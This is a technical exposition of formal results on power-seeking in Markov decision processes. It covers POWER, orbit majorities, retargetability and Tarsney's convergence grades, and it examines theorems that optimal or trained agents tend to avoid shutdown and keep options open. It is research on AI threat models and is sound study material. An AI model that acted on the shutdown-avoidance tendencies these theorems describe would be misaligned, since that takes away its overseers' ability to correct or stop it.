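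However, the majority relation guarantees nothing about any particular reward function. The winner may do worse than the other state under the one someone has in mind, and the relation doesn't limit how much worse. When only off has reward, for example, off is ahead of R-bottom by 1, the largest gap possible for rewards between 0 and 1.

A unanimous ranking, by contrast, holds under any belief about the rewards. The person described earlier is 90% sure that off has the only reward and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other states. Under this belief, at γ = 0.9, start has a POWER of about 0.95 and off has 0.90, so start is still ahead. R-bottom, which won the vote against off, has about 0.03.

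### Tarsney's three grades of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses related distinctions but replaces the decision process with a finite tree of choices and chance events, in which only the final outcome matters to the agent. At each point in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries, the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. The agent may randomise, so this set is convex.

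Tarsney then draws the agent's utilities at random. The distribution must be permutation-invariant, it must give some probability to every region of utility functions with positive volume, and it must give zero probability to indifference among all outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. A ranking of positions in the tree is then

- *weakly convergent* if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one,
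- *strictly convergent* if it is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one,
- *absolutely convergent* if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1.

In each case, "always" covers every distribution that meets the three conditions.

All three grades measure how often the agent prefers one position, not how much it gains. Weak convergence is therefore close to a vote among single reward functions. If a coin toss breaks ties, the agent chooses an option at least half the time exactly when that option is at least as likely to be strictly better as strictly worse. Like that vote, weak convergence does not imply a higher average, as states A and C illustrate.

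Tarsney's framework includes unanimous dominance as a definition of power, which he calls inclusion. One position gives more power than another if its set of lotteries contains the other's and is larger. He proves that inclusion is strictly convergent, using the same separation argument as the hull test. Any added lottery lies outside the smaller set, so some utility function assigns it a higher utility than anything in that set. All utility functions close enough to that one do the same, and together they have positive probability. In all other cases the agent either prefers the larger set or is indifferent and tosses a coin, so overall it chooses the larger set more than half the time.

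Because of those ties, inclusion is not absolutely convergent. For absolute convergence, Tarsney requires every lottery in the smaller set to lie in the interior of the larger one, so that the agent can improve on it in any direction. This condition is so demanding that a position from which the agent can guarantee some outcome never ranks below another in this sense, because an agent that values only that outcome can't do better than getting it for certain.

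Tarsney applies inclusion to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could supposedly produce the same lottery by doing nothing, so the surviving agent's options include the destroyed agent's. He grants that this involves some idealisation, and the eight-state example shows that dominance can depend on it. Start dominates off because an agent in start can enter off, but R-bottom doesn't dominate off, because an agent there can't enter off or produce anything equivalent to it. Tarsney expects that real choices will rarely, if ever, satisfy inclusion, since most actions rule out something that another action would have allowed.

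He therefore also considers inclusion after a relabelling of the outcomes, which corresponds to copying. He states that this relation is weakly but not strictly convergent, and his counterexample works the same way as A and C. One option gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other offers a choice between the lotteries (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the first two outcomes turns the first option's lottery into one of this pair, so the second option contains a copy of the first plus an extra lottery. But the agent still takes the first option whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and the second when its preference is reversed. The extra lottery increases what the agent gains in the second case without making that case more common.

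The positive half of the claim needs a restriction. Tarsney's proof assumes that an agent with randomly drawn utilities is as likely to prefer a set of lotteries to its relabelled version as the other way round. That is correct if the relabelling is an involution, as Turner and colleagues require, but Tarsney's definition allows any permutation. Take the lotteries (3/5, 2/5, 0) and (0, 3/5, 2/5). Moving each probability one place along, and the last one to the front, turns the first lottery into the second, and no simple swap does. By the definition, the two give equal power. Suppose now that the agent values one outcome, chosen at random, and has almost no interest in the other two:

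| Outcome the agent values | Chance under the first lottery | Chance under the second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/5 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2/5 |

The agent prefers the second lottery in two cases out of three. Giving all other utility functions a small probability meets Tarsney's three conditions and barely changes that share. So the relation is not weakly convergent as he defines it. If the zeros are replaced by small probabilities and the first option is widened to include all nearby lotteries, the same example is also a counterexample to his claim that the relabelled version of interiority is strictly convergent. Both claims hold if the relabelling is an involution.

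Relabelling makes more positions comparable, but Tarsney proves that a ranking of every pair of positions can't be even weakly convergent. With three outcomes, his proof compares two options. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other two at probability 1/2 each. The second lets it raise one outcome to probability 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each. An agent that likes all outcomes but one prefers the first option, for an expected utility of 1 against 4/5. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, for 3/5 against 1/2. Which option a randomly drawn agent is more likely to choose depends on whether agents tend to like most outcomes or only one, and permutation invariance is consistent with either.

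## How large the majority is

When one state's options contain a copy of another's, Proposition 6.6 guarantees only that the first state wins or ties the vote in every orbit. The proof matches votes through a single swap, which cannot prove more than a tie. But when all eight rewards are different, R-bottom gets twice as many votes as off.

Turner and colleagues left open whether the majority must be larger when many relabellings, not just one, show that one set of options contains a copy of another. Turner and Tadepalli answer that it must, provided the relabellings also send the opposing votes to different places.

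### Majorities of n to one

Let A and B be two options, and let f(A) and f(B) be the quantities to compare, such as the POWER of two states. Definition 3.2 of the 2022 paper says that B has an n-fold majority over A when, in every orbit,

the number of elements with f(B) > f(A) ≥ n × the number of elements with f(B) < f(A).

With n = 1 this is the orbit-majority relation.

To prove such a majority, Turner and Tadepalli use a property called multiple retargetability (Definition 3.5). It requires n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ for each orbit. For every element R of the orbit that favours A, these must meet three conditions:

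1. Each φᵢ·R favours B.
2. Each φᵢ·R is an allowed reward function. This matters only if some reward functions are ruled out in advance.
3. Two different permutations never give the same result. That is, φᵢ·R ≠ φⱼ·R′ whenever i ≠ j, even if R and R′ are different elements that favour A.

By Theorem 3.6, B then has an *n*-fold majority. The proof is by counting. Suppose that *a* elements of an orbit favour A. Applying φ₁ to them gives *a* distinct elements, because a permutation never maps two reward functions to the same one. By conditions 1 and 2, all of these are allowed and favour B. Each of the other permutations gives *a* elements in the same way, and by condition 3 these *n* groups do not overlap. So at least *n* × *a* elements favour B.

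The simplified Pac-Man game has one death outcome and two survival outcomes, few enough to count every permutation of the reward function. The agent picks the outcome with the highest utility.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Agent picks | How to get this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death | |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death | |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | swap death and cherry in row 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | swap death and cherry in row 2 |
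| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | swap death and apple in row 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | swap death and apple in row 2 |

One swap always puts the 10 on the cherry and the other always puts it on the apple, so the two swaps never produce the same reward function. The two votes for death therefore give four votes for survival.

### When the images overlap

Without condition 3, the count fails. Turner and Tadepalli show this with an artificial decision rule for the same three outcomes, now with the values 1, 2 and 3. In the order death, cherry, apple, the rule favours death for (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and survival for the other three orderings. Each swap turns all three votes for death into votes for survival, which gives six results. But each result appears twice. For example, swapping death and cherry in (1, 3, 2) gives (3, 1, 2), and so does swapping death and apple in (2, 1, 3). So only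 three orderings favour survival, and the vote is a 3 to 3 draw.

Ordinary environments have the same problem. Suppose an agent must choose between two terminal states, off and x, and the environment has fourteen other states that it can't reach. To show that x's options contain a copy of off's, we can use any involution that swaps off with x, whatever it does to the fourteen unreachable states. There are 2,390,480 such involutions, but they all send the votes for off to the same set of votes for x, so off beats x exactly as often as x beats off. The answer to the 2021 question, taken literally, is therefore no, because a million relabellings may guarantee nothing more than one does.

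Turner and Tadepalli rule this out in their definition of *n copies*. B contains n copies of A if n involutions each send A to a part of B and leave the copies made by the others in place. R-bottom, for instance, gives access to two copies of the one future available from off. One involution swaps off with R-top and leaves R-bottom in place, and the other swaps off with R-bottom and leaves R-top in place. They prove that n copies give an n-fold majority in average optimal value, for distributions as well as for single reward functions. So R-bottom wins against off by at least 2 to 1 in every orbit that is not entirely tied. All the earlier votes between the two meet this bound.

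### Counting terminal options

At γ = 1 the agent maximises its average reward per step, so only the states where it ends up matter. Suppose option B leads to a choice among k terminal states and option A to a choice among m others. If all rewards are different, exactly one of these k + m states has the highest reward among them. Swapping the rewards of any two of these states turns each orbit element in which one is best into an element in which the other is best. Each state is therefore best equally often, and the vote splits k to m between B and A.

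If k = nm, the split is n to 1, so B's share of the orbit is n/(n+1). For example, two survival outcomes against one death outcome give a share of 2/3, and a thousand against one would give 99.9%.

In the eight-state example, the agent can go from start to any of four states and stay there: off, L-bottom, R-top and R-bottom. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that avoiding off gives the highest average reward for at least three quarters of every orbit. The true share can be slightly higher, because the agent can also alternate between L-top and L-bottom. With independent uniform rewards, off is best about 23.5% of the time, rather than 25%.

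The theorem's bound depends only on how many whole copies of the smaller set fit in the larger one. When three terminal states are compared with two, only one copy of the pair fits among the three, so the theorem guarantees only a tie, although the vote is 3 to 2 when all the rewards are different. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the exact ratio holds more generally. For terminal states and single reward functions, we can prove it even when some rewards are equal.

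Fix which rewards go to the k + m states, with k at least as large as m, and suppose that j of the states share the highest reward. Every way of placing those j top rewards is equally common in the orbit. B is strictly ahead when all of them fall among its k states, and A is strictly ahead when all of them fall among its m. If j is larger than m, A can't be strictly ahead. Otherwise, B's wins divided by A's wins is

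k/m × (k−1)/(m−1) × … × (k−j+1)/(m−j+1).

Every factor is at least 1, so the product is at least k/m.

When the options are not all terminal, the size of the majority can also depend on the rewards themselves. The right room contains only one copy of the left, which guarantees only that R-bottom does at least as well as L-bottom in the vote. At γ = 1 with independent uniform rewards, R-bottom is ahead in about 60% of cases. If the eight rewards are instead 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 10,000,000, each permutation's vote goes to the room with the largest reward in its top or bottom state. This holds even if that reward is at L-top, because collecting it every other step still beats anything in the right room. Each of the four states has the largest of their rewards equally often, so the overall vote is an exact draw.

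### How ties change the share

A majority of n to one is a share of n/(n+1) only if there are no ties. In general, the n-fold relation guarantees that B does *at least as well* as A in at least n/(n+1) of each orbit. Equivalently, A is strictly ahead in at most 1/(n+1) of the orbit.

If the three Pac-Man utilities are instead 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has three elements. Survival is strictly better when death gets the 0, and the best survival outcome ties with death in the other two. The vote is 1 to 0, which satisfies the 2-fold relation, and survival is optimal in all three elements. But death is also optimal in two of the three, the same share that the theorem guarantees for survival.

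Turner's blog post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* states the result informally. It says that if one set of policies lets an agent do n times as many things as another, the larger set is optimal over the smaller for at least n/(n+1) of the permuted versions of every reward function. This is correct only if "optimal" includes ties. Turner also conjectures that, for almost all reward functions, the larger set is *strictly* better for at least this share of the permuted versions. For terminal states at γ = 1, the k to m count proves the conjecture, since the set of reward functions with two equal rewards has zero volume.

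The post also shows that rounding to whole copies matters little when the numbers are large. If dying leads to 2 terminal states and living leads to 51, whole copies give a share of 25/26 and the exact ratio gives 51/53, both about 96.2%.

### When some permutations are not allowed

So far, every permuted version of a reward function has counted in the vote. Turner and Tadepalli also allow a restricted set Θ of possible reward functions. The *orbit inside Θ* contains only the permuted versions in Θ, and only these count.

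In the Pac-Man table, if no allowed assignment gives the apple the highest utility, the last two rows disappear and the vote becomes 2 to 2. If the cherry can't have the highest utility either, only the two votes for death remain. If instead only death can't have the highest utility, survival wins 4 to 0.

Removing an assignment can weaken the theorem's guarantee more than it changes the vote. If we remove only (0, 5, 10), survival still wins by 3 to 2. But swapping death with the apple no longer works for row 1, so condition 2 rules out that swap altogether, and the theorem guarantees only a draw.

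Such restrictions matter because people seldom choose a separate reward for every state. They usually reward a few features, and *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* notes that a permuted reward function may be impossible to express in terms of those features. Turner and Tadepalli work through an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first room holds a key and later rooms hold swords, torches and amulets. Suppose an agent maximises the reward of the screen it sees at step 1,000.

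If each screen can have any reward, the majority in favour of leaving the first room is very large. It is guaranteed to be at least n to 1, where n is the number of screens the agent can see only by leaving, divided by the number of other screens and rounded down. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of the items the agent holds, with positive weights, only four weights can be permuted. The guaranteed majority is then 3 to 1, because three of the four kinds of item lie outside the first room.

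### Goals compatible with training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) applies the theorem to the goals an agent might have learned from training. Its set Θ contains every reward function under which the agent's learned behaviour is optimal in all the states it visited during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training. When the coin was moved, trained agents ignored it and went to the end.

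The agent then enters a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Krakovna and Kramar assume that its goal is drawn uniformly at random from Θ, that no reward is negative, and that it collects the reward for shutdown only once. They also assume that it can't return from the new state to any training state.

The permutations swap the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, which the agent can reach and keep returning to. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to the recurrent state, with a visit at the next step counted as 1. Suppose V is greater than 1 and the agent strictly prefers shutdown.

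- Before the swap, let the shutdown state have reward x and the recurrent state reward y. Carrying on is worth at least V × y, so x is greater than V × y and therefore greater than y.
- After the swap, carrying on is worth at least V × x. That is more than x, and so more than y, which is now the value of shutdown. The agent carries on.

Different swaps always give different results, because the state that receives x then has a higher reward than every other recurrent state with V above 1. If n recurrent states have V above 1 and condition 2 also holds, at least n/(n+1) of the goals in Θ lead the agent to avoid shutdown. A recurrent state that the agent can enter immediately and stay in has V above 1 for any γ above 0. If the agent needs six steps to reach the state, V is above 1 only when γ is above about 0.755. So n grows as γ approaches 1.

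Condition 2 needs a further assumption, however. Permuting the rewards of unvisited states can affect whether a goal fits the training if the agent was able to reach those states during training and chose not to. Krakovna and Kramar argue that it can't, but their assumption rules out only travel from the new state to the training states, not travel in the other direction.

Take an environment with four states: training, new, shutdown and loop. From training the agent can stay or move to new, and from new it can shut down or enter loop and stay there. It has learned to stay in training. Let γ be 0.9, and give one state a reward of 1, another 0.5 and the remaining two 0. Of the twelve possible assignments, five make staying in training optimal:

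| Training | New | Shutdown | Loop | Best choice in the new state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | shut down |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | enter loop |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | shut down |

Shutdown wins by 2 to 1, which the theorem with n = 1 would rule out. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and loop in the last row would make leaving worth 8.6 and staying worth 5, so the swapped goal does not fit the training. The theorem holds if we also assume that the agent can't reach the shutdown state or the recurrent states from any training state. CoinRun meets this condition within a level, since the coin does not move.

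The rule that shutdown gives its reward only once also has a large effect. Suppose that the only alternative to shutdown is a state the agent can enter immediately and stay in, that γ is 0.9, and that both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The theorem guarantees that the agent avoids shutdown under at least half of goals. The actual share is 95%, because the agent shuts down only if the shutdown reward is more than ten times the other. Subtracting 1 from every reward breaks the assumption that no reward is negative. Staying then gives a negative reward at every step, and the agent shuts down under 95% of goals. The same shift changes nothing in the eight-state example, where the agent collects the reward for off forever.

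## From powerful states to optimal actions

The title *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* joins the claim that an action leads to states with more POWER for most reward functions with the claim that the action is optimal for most reward functions. The first claim is about what an agent could achieve after acting, whatever its goal, and the second is about what an agent with a particular goal should do now. An early draft, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), already warned that agents "don't always tend towards states with the highest POWER."

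### Optimality probability

The optimality probability of an action in a given state is the chance that a reward function drawn from a given distribution has an optimal policy that takes the action in that state. If the reward function is known, the probability is 1 or 0. When several actions tie for best, each counts as optimal, so the probabilities can add up to more than 1.

In a vote over single reward functions, a permuted version of the reward function counts as a vote for one action over another only if the first is optimal and the second is not. It counts for neither if the two tie for best or if a third action beats both.

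With independent uniform rewards, the three moves from start in the eight-state example compare as follows:

| Move from start | POWER of the next state as γ approaches 1 | Chance of being optimal as γ approaches 0 | Chance of being optimal as γ approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter off | 0.500 | 33.3% | 23.5% |
| go left | 0.583 | 33.3% | 29.4% |
| go right | 0.667 | 33.3% | 47.1% |

When γ is close to 0, only the reward of the next state matters, and each of the three next states is equally likely to have the highest. When γ is close to 1, only the best place to end up matters. Off, R-top and R-bottom are each best 23.5% of the time, and the left room is best the rest of the time.

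Going right is optimal more often than any other action, but less than half the time. "Right tends to be optimal over left" compares only two actions, so it does not mean that an optimal agent will probably go right.

### The two parts of Proposition 6.9

Proposition 6.9 of the 2021 paper contains both claims, under different side conditions. It concerns two actions a and a′ available in a state s. Each action has a set of visit distributions, which are those from s of all policies that choose that action whenever they are in s. The premise is that the set for a contains a copy of the set for a′.

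1. If the agent can't return to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER as a′ in the ≥most sense, at every discount rate. If the next state depends on chance, POWER here means its expected value.
2. If a and a′ are the only actions in s that can lead to the states that may follow either of them, then the optimality probability of a is ≥most that of a′, at every discount rate. (Other actions with exactly the same effects as a or a′ do no harm.)

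Both parts apply when comparing going right with going left from start. After going left, the agent has four distinct futures, because it enters L-top or L-bottom first and then either settles in L-bottom or keeps alternating. After going right, it has six, because it can also settle in R-top. Swapping L-in with R-in, L-top with R-top and L-bottom with R-bottom turns the four left-hand futures into four of the six right-hand ones. The agent can't return to start from the left room, which satisfies the first side condition. No other move from start leads into either room, which satisfies the second.

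We can check the optimality vote by hand. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, right wins when the 1 is in the right room and left wins when it is in the left room, so the vote is 3 to 3. If one state has 0 and the rest have 1, right wins when the 0 is on L-in or L-bottom, since the agent can't avoid either after going left. Left wins only when the 0 is on R-in, so right wins the vote 2 to 1, with five ties.

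The first side condition is there because POWER lets the agent choose freely later. If the agent could return to s after a′, it might then pick some other action, and the set for a′ leaves out all such futures.

The second condition prevents other actions from affecting the vote. As with POWER, swapping the two rooms' rewards gives each vote for left a matching vote for right, but here the swap must also leave the value of entering the off state unchanged. If a third action also led into one of the rooms, the swap would change that action's value too.

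A small example shows what can go wrong when the side condition fails. From the starting state, an agent can enter terminal state x, terminal state y, or a waiting state w that leads to x. The first two moves are copies of each other, so they would tie in every vote if the side condition didn't matter. In this example, γ is 0.9, and the starting state, w, x and y have the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

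- If x has the highest reward of the three destinations w, x and y, entering x directly is best. This happens in 8 of the 24 orders.
- If y has the highest, entering y is best, in another 8.
- If w has the highest and y the second highest, entering y is still best, because waiting would lead the agent to the worst of the three. This adds 4 for y.
- If w has the highest and x the second highest, the agent does best to wait and then enter x, so neither direct move is optimal.

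Entering y wins by 12 to 8, although x and y split every POWER vote evenly. The waiting route takes votes only from x.

### Where the agent ends up

Other results in the 2021 paper concern agents that maximise average reward per step, which is one way to interpret γ = 1. An agent's long-run state distribution is the share of time it spends in each state as the number of steps goes to infinity. An agent that stays in off spends all its time there, and one that alternates between L-top and L-bottom spends half its time in each. POWER at γ = 1 is the average, over reward functions, of the highest average reward per step that any available long-run distribution gives.

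Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of long-run distributions, D and D′, that the agent can reach from the same state. It requires that D contain a copy of D′, and that the distributions in D and D′ share no states with the agent's other long-run options, not counting options that are never uniquely best. Then, for most reward functions in the ≥most sense, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain a distribution with the highest average reward.

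Let D be the long-run distributions reachable from start in the right room, and D′ those in the left. Swapping the rooms copies D′ into D, and the only other option, staying in off, uses neither room. Agents that maximise average reward therefore tend to end up in the right room rather than the left.

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state where the agent can stay forever. If there is at least one other such state, average-optimal agents tend to end up outside the first state. If there are at least two others, the reverse tendency no longer holds. In the eight-state example, placing a reward of 1 on each state in turn gives a vote of 4 to 1 for ending up outside the off state, with three ties when the reward is on start, L-in or R-in.

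The corollary covers only where an agent settles, not which states it passes through. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. Robots that maximise average reward tend not to idle there forever, but they may still cross the centre.

If the model represents shutdown as a terminal state, an agent that enters it can't leave, so an agent that ends up elsewhere must never have entered it. Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown in many such models.

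The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. The example keeps the game's rules for movement and ghosts but replaces its score with an arbitrary reward function. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final configuration. Going left leads to immediate death, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible long-run distributions, so average-optimal policies tend not to go left. This does not imply that they tend to survive indefinitely, because each final screen is a separate terminal state and an agent may avoid the ghost now to reach a later game-over screen that its reward function favours.

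The 2019 draft includes an example of shutdown avoidance in an eleven-state grid from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The agent can stay in any of the eleven states, one of which represents shutdown. If rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state has a 1/11 probability of being the best place to stay, so for γ close enough to 1, agents avoid shutdown under 10/11 of reward functions. According to the draft, this is true "no matter how complex the preventative action" needed to avoid shutdown.

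The last point depends on a discount factor γ very close to 1. In the limit as γ approaches 1, a finite number of preparatory steps doesn't reduce the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.9, twenty such steps would cut that weight to about 12%.

None of this involves other agents either. Thorstad points out that an agent can preserve its own options without disempowering humans, so the claim that it would disempower them needs a separate argument.

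### More POWER but less often optimal

Proposition B.1 of the 2021 paper shows that the two claims can conflict for a single distribution of rewards, and Proposition B.4 extends the conflict to the majority relation. The proofs use an environment where seeking POWER is a detour. The following layout reproduces their numbers.

An agent at a crossroads can go north or north-east. In the north state, it can stay forever or move to the north-east state. From the north-east state, it must enter one of two terminal states, p or q. So it can settle in three states: north, p and q.

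At γ = 1, the POWER of the north state is the average of the highest of three rewards, which is 3/4 for independent uniform rewards. The north-east state has a POWER of only 2/3 because only p and q are available from it. But when γ is close to 1, going north is optimal only if north itself has the highest reward, which happens with probability 1/3. If p or q has the highest reward, which happens with probability 2/3, going north-east is optimal because the route through north takes an extra step.

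At γ = 1, the POWER comparison holds under every reward function, because the best of north, p and q is at least as good as the better of p and q. So even the strictest comparison of states, dominance under every reward function, does not determine which action is optimal.

Splitting up POWER shows where the discrepancy comes from. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper, described how to do this in a comment on *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a 2019 forum post by Turner (as TurnTrout). For independent uniform rewards, a state's POWER is a sum of contributions from its possible futures, each weighted by how often that future is optimal. At the north state, the three places to settle contribute 1/4 each. Only the contribution from settling in north gives an agent at the crossroads a reason to go north. The agent can reach the other two places sooner by going north-east.

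Turner and colleagues offer another explanation, that optimality probability behaves like a median and POWER like a mean. This can't be the reason at the crossroads, where north has at least as much POWER under every reward function, but it fits an example from an earlier version of the paper. In that example, the agent can either enter a terminal state immediately or walk through two corridor states and then choose between two other terminal states. Each reward is drawn independently between 0 and 1 and has probability x² of falling below x. A single draw has a mean of 2/3 but exceeds it with probability 5/9, because draws below the mean are less common and, on average, further from it.

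At γ = 0.12, the immediate terminal state has a POWER of 0.667 and the first corridor state has 0.683. The corridor route earns a weighted average reward W, with weights of 0.88 on the first corridor state, 0.1056 on the second and 0.0144 on the better of the two final states. The immediate terminal state's reward exceeds W with probability 1 minus the average of W², or about 51%. The action that leads to less POWER is therefore optimal slightly more often.

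The conflict at the crossroads also depends on how one interprets γ = 1. Turner and colleagues define optimality probability at γ = 1 as a limit as γ approaches 1, so a policy that wastes one step is still not optimal. An agent that maximises average reward is indifferent to any finite delay. This reverses the ranking, because going north is always an optimal first move for such an agent, since all three places remain within reach, while going north-east is optimal only two thirds of the time. They leave the connection between the two criteria to future work.

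No such detour is possible at a true fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run distributions. If the first action's set contains a copy of the second's, and neither set shares states with the agent's other options, the first action tends to lead to more POWER than the second and to be average-optimal over it. Turner and colleagues expect such forks to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

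### The objection about two-state cycles

According to an informal summary of these results, at least half of reward functions favour one action over another if the first leads to a part of the environment that contains a copy of the part the second leads to. The summary excluded actions that leave the agent where it is, but a commenter in an online discussion objected that a cycle of two states causes the same problem.

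A four-state environment from that discussion shows this. From a hub, the agent can stay, move to a side state, or move to a gate. From the side state, it can stay or return to the hub. From the gate, it can stay or move to a field, which it can never leave. So after moving to the gate, the agent can settle in the gate or the field. After moving to the side state, it can settle in the side state or the hub, and this pair of options is a copy of the gate and the field. It can also still reach both of those.

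When γ is close to 1 and rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, stepping aside is optimal only if the side state has the highest reward of the four, which happens a quarter of the time. Leaving is optimal if the gate or the field has the highest reward, which happens half the time. This contradicts the informal rule, which implies that stepping aside should be optimal at least as often as leaving.

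The published proposition does not contain this mistake, because it compares policies that choose the same action every time they are in the hub. A policy that moves from the hub to the side state can stay there or go back and forth forever, but it can't return to the hub and stay. Its futures include no copy of "pass through the gate and settle in the field", so Proposition 6.9 does not apply. The objection was to the summary's wording, which its writer corrected by requiring the two actions to lead to separate parts of the environment.

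POWER and optimality also conflict in this example, because the action that is optimal twice as often leads to the state with less POWER. With uniform rewards at γ = 1, that action leads to the gate, which has a POWER of 2/3. The side state has a POWER of 4/5, since all four places are within reach.

### Options that the agent cannot find

An optimal agent is assumed to know every route through its environment. Appendix C of the 2021 paper drops this assumption in a variant of POWER for limited agents. Its motivating example has 10 to the power 10¹⁰ actions.

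Half of the actions in the starting state lead to a left state and half to a right state. In the left state, half of the actions lead to terminal state 1 and half to terminal state 2. In the right state, one action leads to terminal state 3, one to terminal state 4, and all the others to terminal state 5. An agent that explores at random will soon find states 1, 2 and 5, but it has almost no chance of finding 3 or 4 in any reasonable time.

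Turner and colleagues call the variant suboptimal POWER. For independent uniform rewards at γ = 1, it depends on what the agent knows:

| What the agent knows | Left state | Right state | Starting state | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| the routes to 1, 2 and 5 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| all routes | 2/3 | 3/4 | 5/6 | 2/5 |

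By Proposition 6.6, the right state's ordinary POWER is ≥most the left state's, and going right is optimal 3/5 of the time. But the agent that knows three routes goes left in two cases out of three, and the left state gives it more of the POWER it can use. The agent can also gain power by learning more routes, without moving.

### Decision procedures that can be retargeted

The 2022 extension drops the assumption of optimality. Turner presents it in his thesis as the step from optimal policies to learned ones. In a May 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the earlier results, he writes that the follow-up "treated reward functions more realistically."

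Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of each possible choice. Let A and B be two sets of choices. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. B then wins or ties the vote in every orbit. Theorem 3.6 is the version with several permutations, and it gives majorities of n to one.

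The paper's warm-up example is the first move in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player can press up, down, left or right, or jump. The set A contains only "down", and the set B contains the other four actions.

- A procedure that picks an action at random ignores the parameter and chooses from B with probability 4/5. It is trivially retargetable, because no parameter favours A.
- A greedy procedure takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Whenever that is "down", swapping its reward with that of "jump" makes the procedure jump. The same works for the other three actions, which gives B a majority of at least 4 to 1.
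- A learning procedure tries actions for a fixed number of trials, estimates their rewards and then takes the one that looks best. It may never have tried the best action, but Turner and Tadepalli prove that B still has a majority of at least 4 to 1.
- A stubborn procedure always chooses "down". No permutation of the rewards changes its choice, so it is not retargetable and always chooses from A, although B has four times as many actions.

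The stubborn procedure shows that a larger set of options is not enough to produce a tendency. A procedure must also respond to the parameter in the right way.

The result also depends on whether the parameter sets rewards for immediate actions or for later states. Suppose the player will die unless it presses "down" first. A greedy procedure with a separate reward for each of the five actions tends to press something else and die. An optimal agent with rewards for later states tends to press "down", because surviving lets it reach more of them. Both procedures are retargetable, the first over immediate actions and the second over outcomes.

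For a trained agent, the procedure is the whole training process, which takes a reward function and produces a policy, perhaps a different one on each run. The vote is then over reward functions that a designer might use in training, and the resulting policy need not be optimal for any of them.

Whether training is retargetable depends on what the learner can discover. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Rewards for items in other rooms can't affect what it learns, so no permutation of the item rewards makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, the algorithm that solved the game, to be much more retargetable than DQN because it can discover far more combinations of items and remember how to reach them.

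Between these two they consider an algorithm that can explore three more rooms. It can end with nothing or a key if it stays in the first room, and with a sword, or a sword and a key, if it leaves. They argue that if the learned policy stays, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping the two rewards would make it leave. But given their list of outcomes, a learner that finds the best one never stays when both rewards are positive, because a sword and a key together are worth more than a key alone. The majority for leaving still holds, but the swap isn't needed to show it.

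They infer from such cases that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, since a useful method can train an agent for many different tasks. Suppose the only reward is for remaining in the game's opening state. Almost any learner will stay there. If the reward moves to the game's final state, only a learner good enough to finish the game will change its behaviour. The link between capability and retargetability is a conjecture, as is their expectation that a procedure which gradually approaches optimal behaviour will show the same tendencies after finitely many steps.

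## What the count depends on and what it says about an actual agent

The orbit-majority relation is defined by moving rewards from state to state, so its results depend on what counts as one state. The eight-state example has a single off state, but a machine can be off with its standby lamp showing red, green or blue. If the model gives each colour its own state, the vote between shutdown and the right room has a different result.

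### Dividing the shutdown state

Suppose off is replaced with an entrance, off-in, from which the agent must move to one of three terminal states, off-1, off-2 or off-3. When all rewards are different, the vote for agents that maximise average reward splits in proportion to the number of places to settle on each side. The right room has two, R-top and R-bottom, and shutdown now has three instead of one, so the vote changes from 2-1 against shutdown to 3-2 in favour.

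The left room does not affect this ratio. Some permuted versions make the left room better than both alternatives and so count for neither side, but this reduces both sides' votes by the same proportion.

POWER reverses as well. With independent uniform rewards, POWER at every discount rate is 3/4 for off-in, the average of the highest of three rewards, and 2/3 for R-bottom, the average of the highest of two. The three options at off-in include a copy of the two at R-bottom, so off-in is ≥most R-bottom, and the reversal is not due to the uniform distribution.

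Further division strengthens the effect. The last two columns below assume independent uniform rewards, and the last one also assumes that γ approaches 1.

| Shutdown states to choose from | Split against the right room | POWER on entering shutdown | Chance that shutting down is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.500 | 23.5% |
| 2 | 2 to 2 | 0.667 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3 to 2 | 0.750 | 48.6% |
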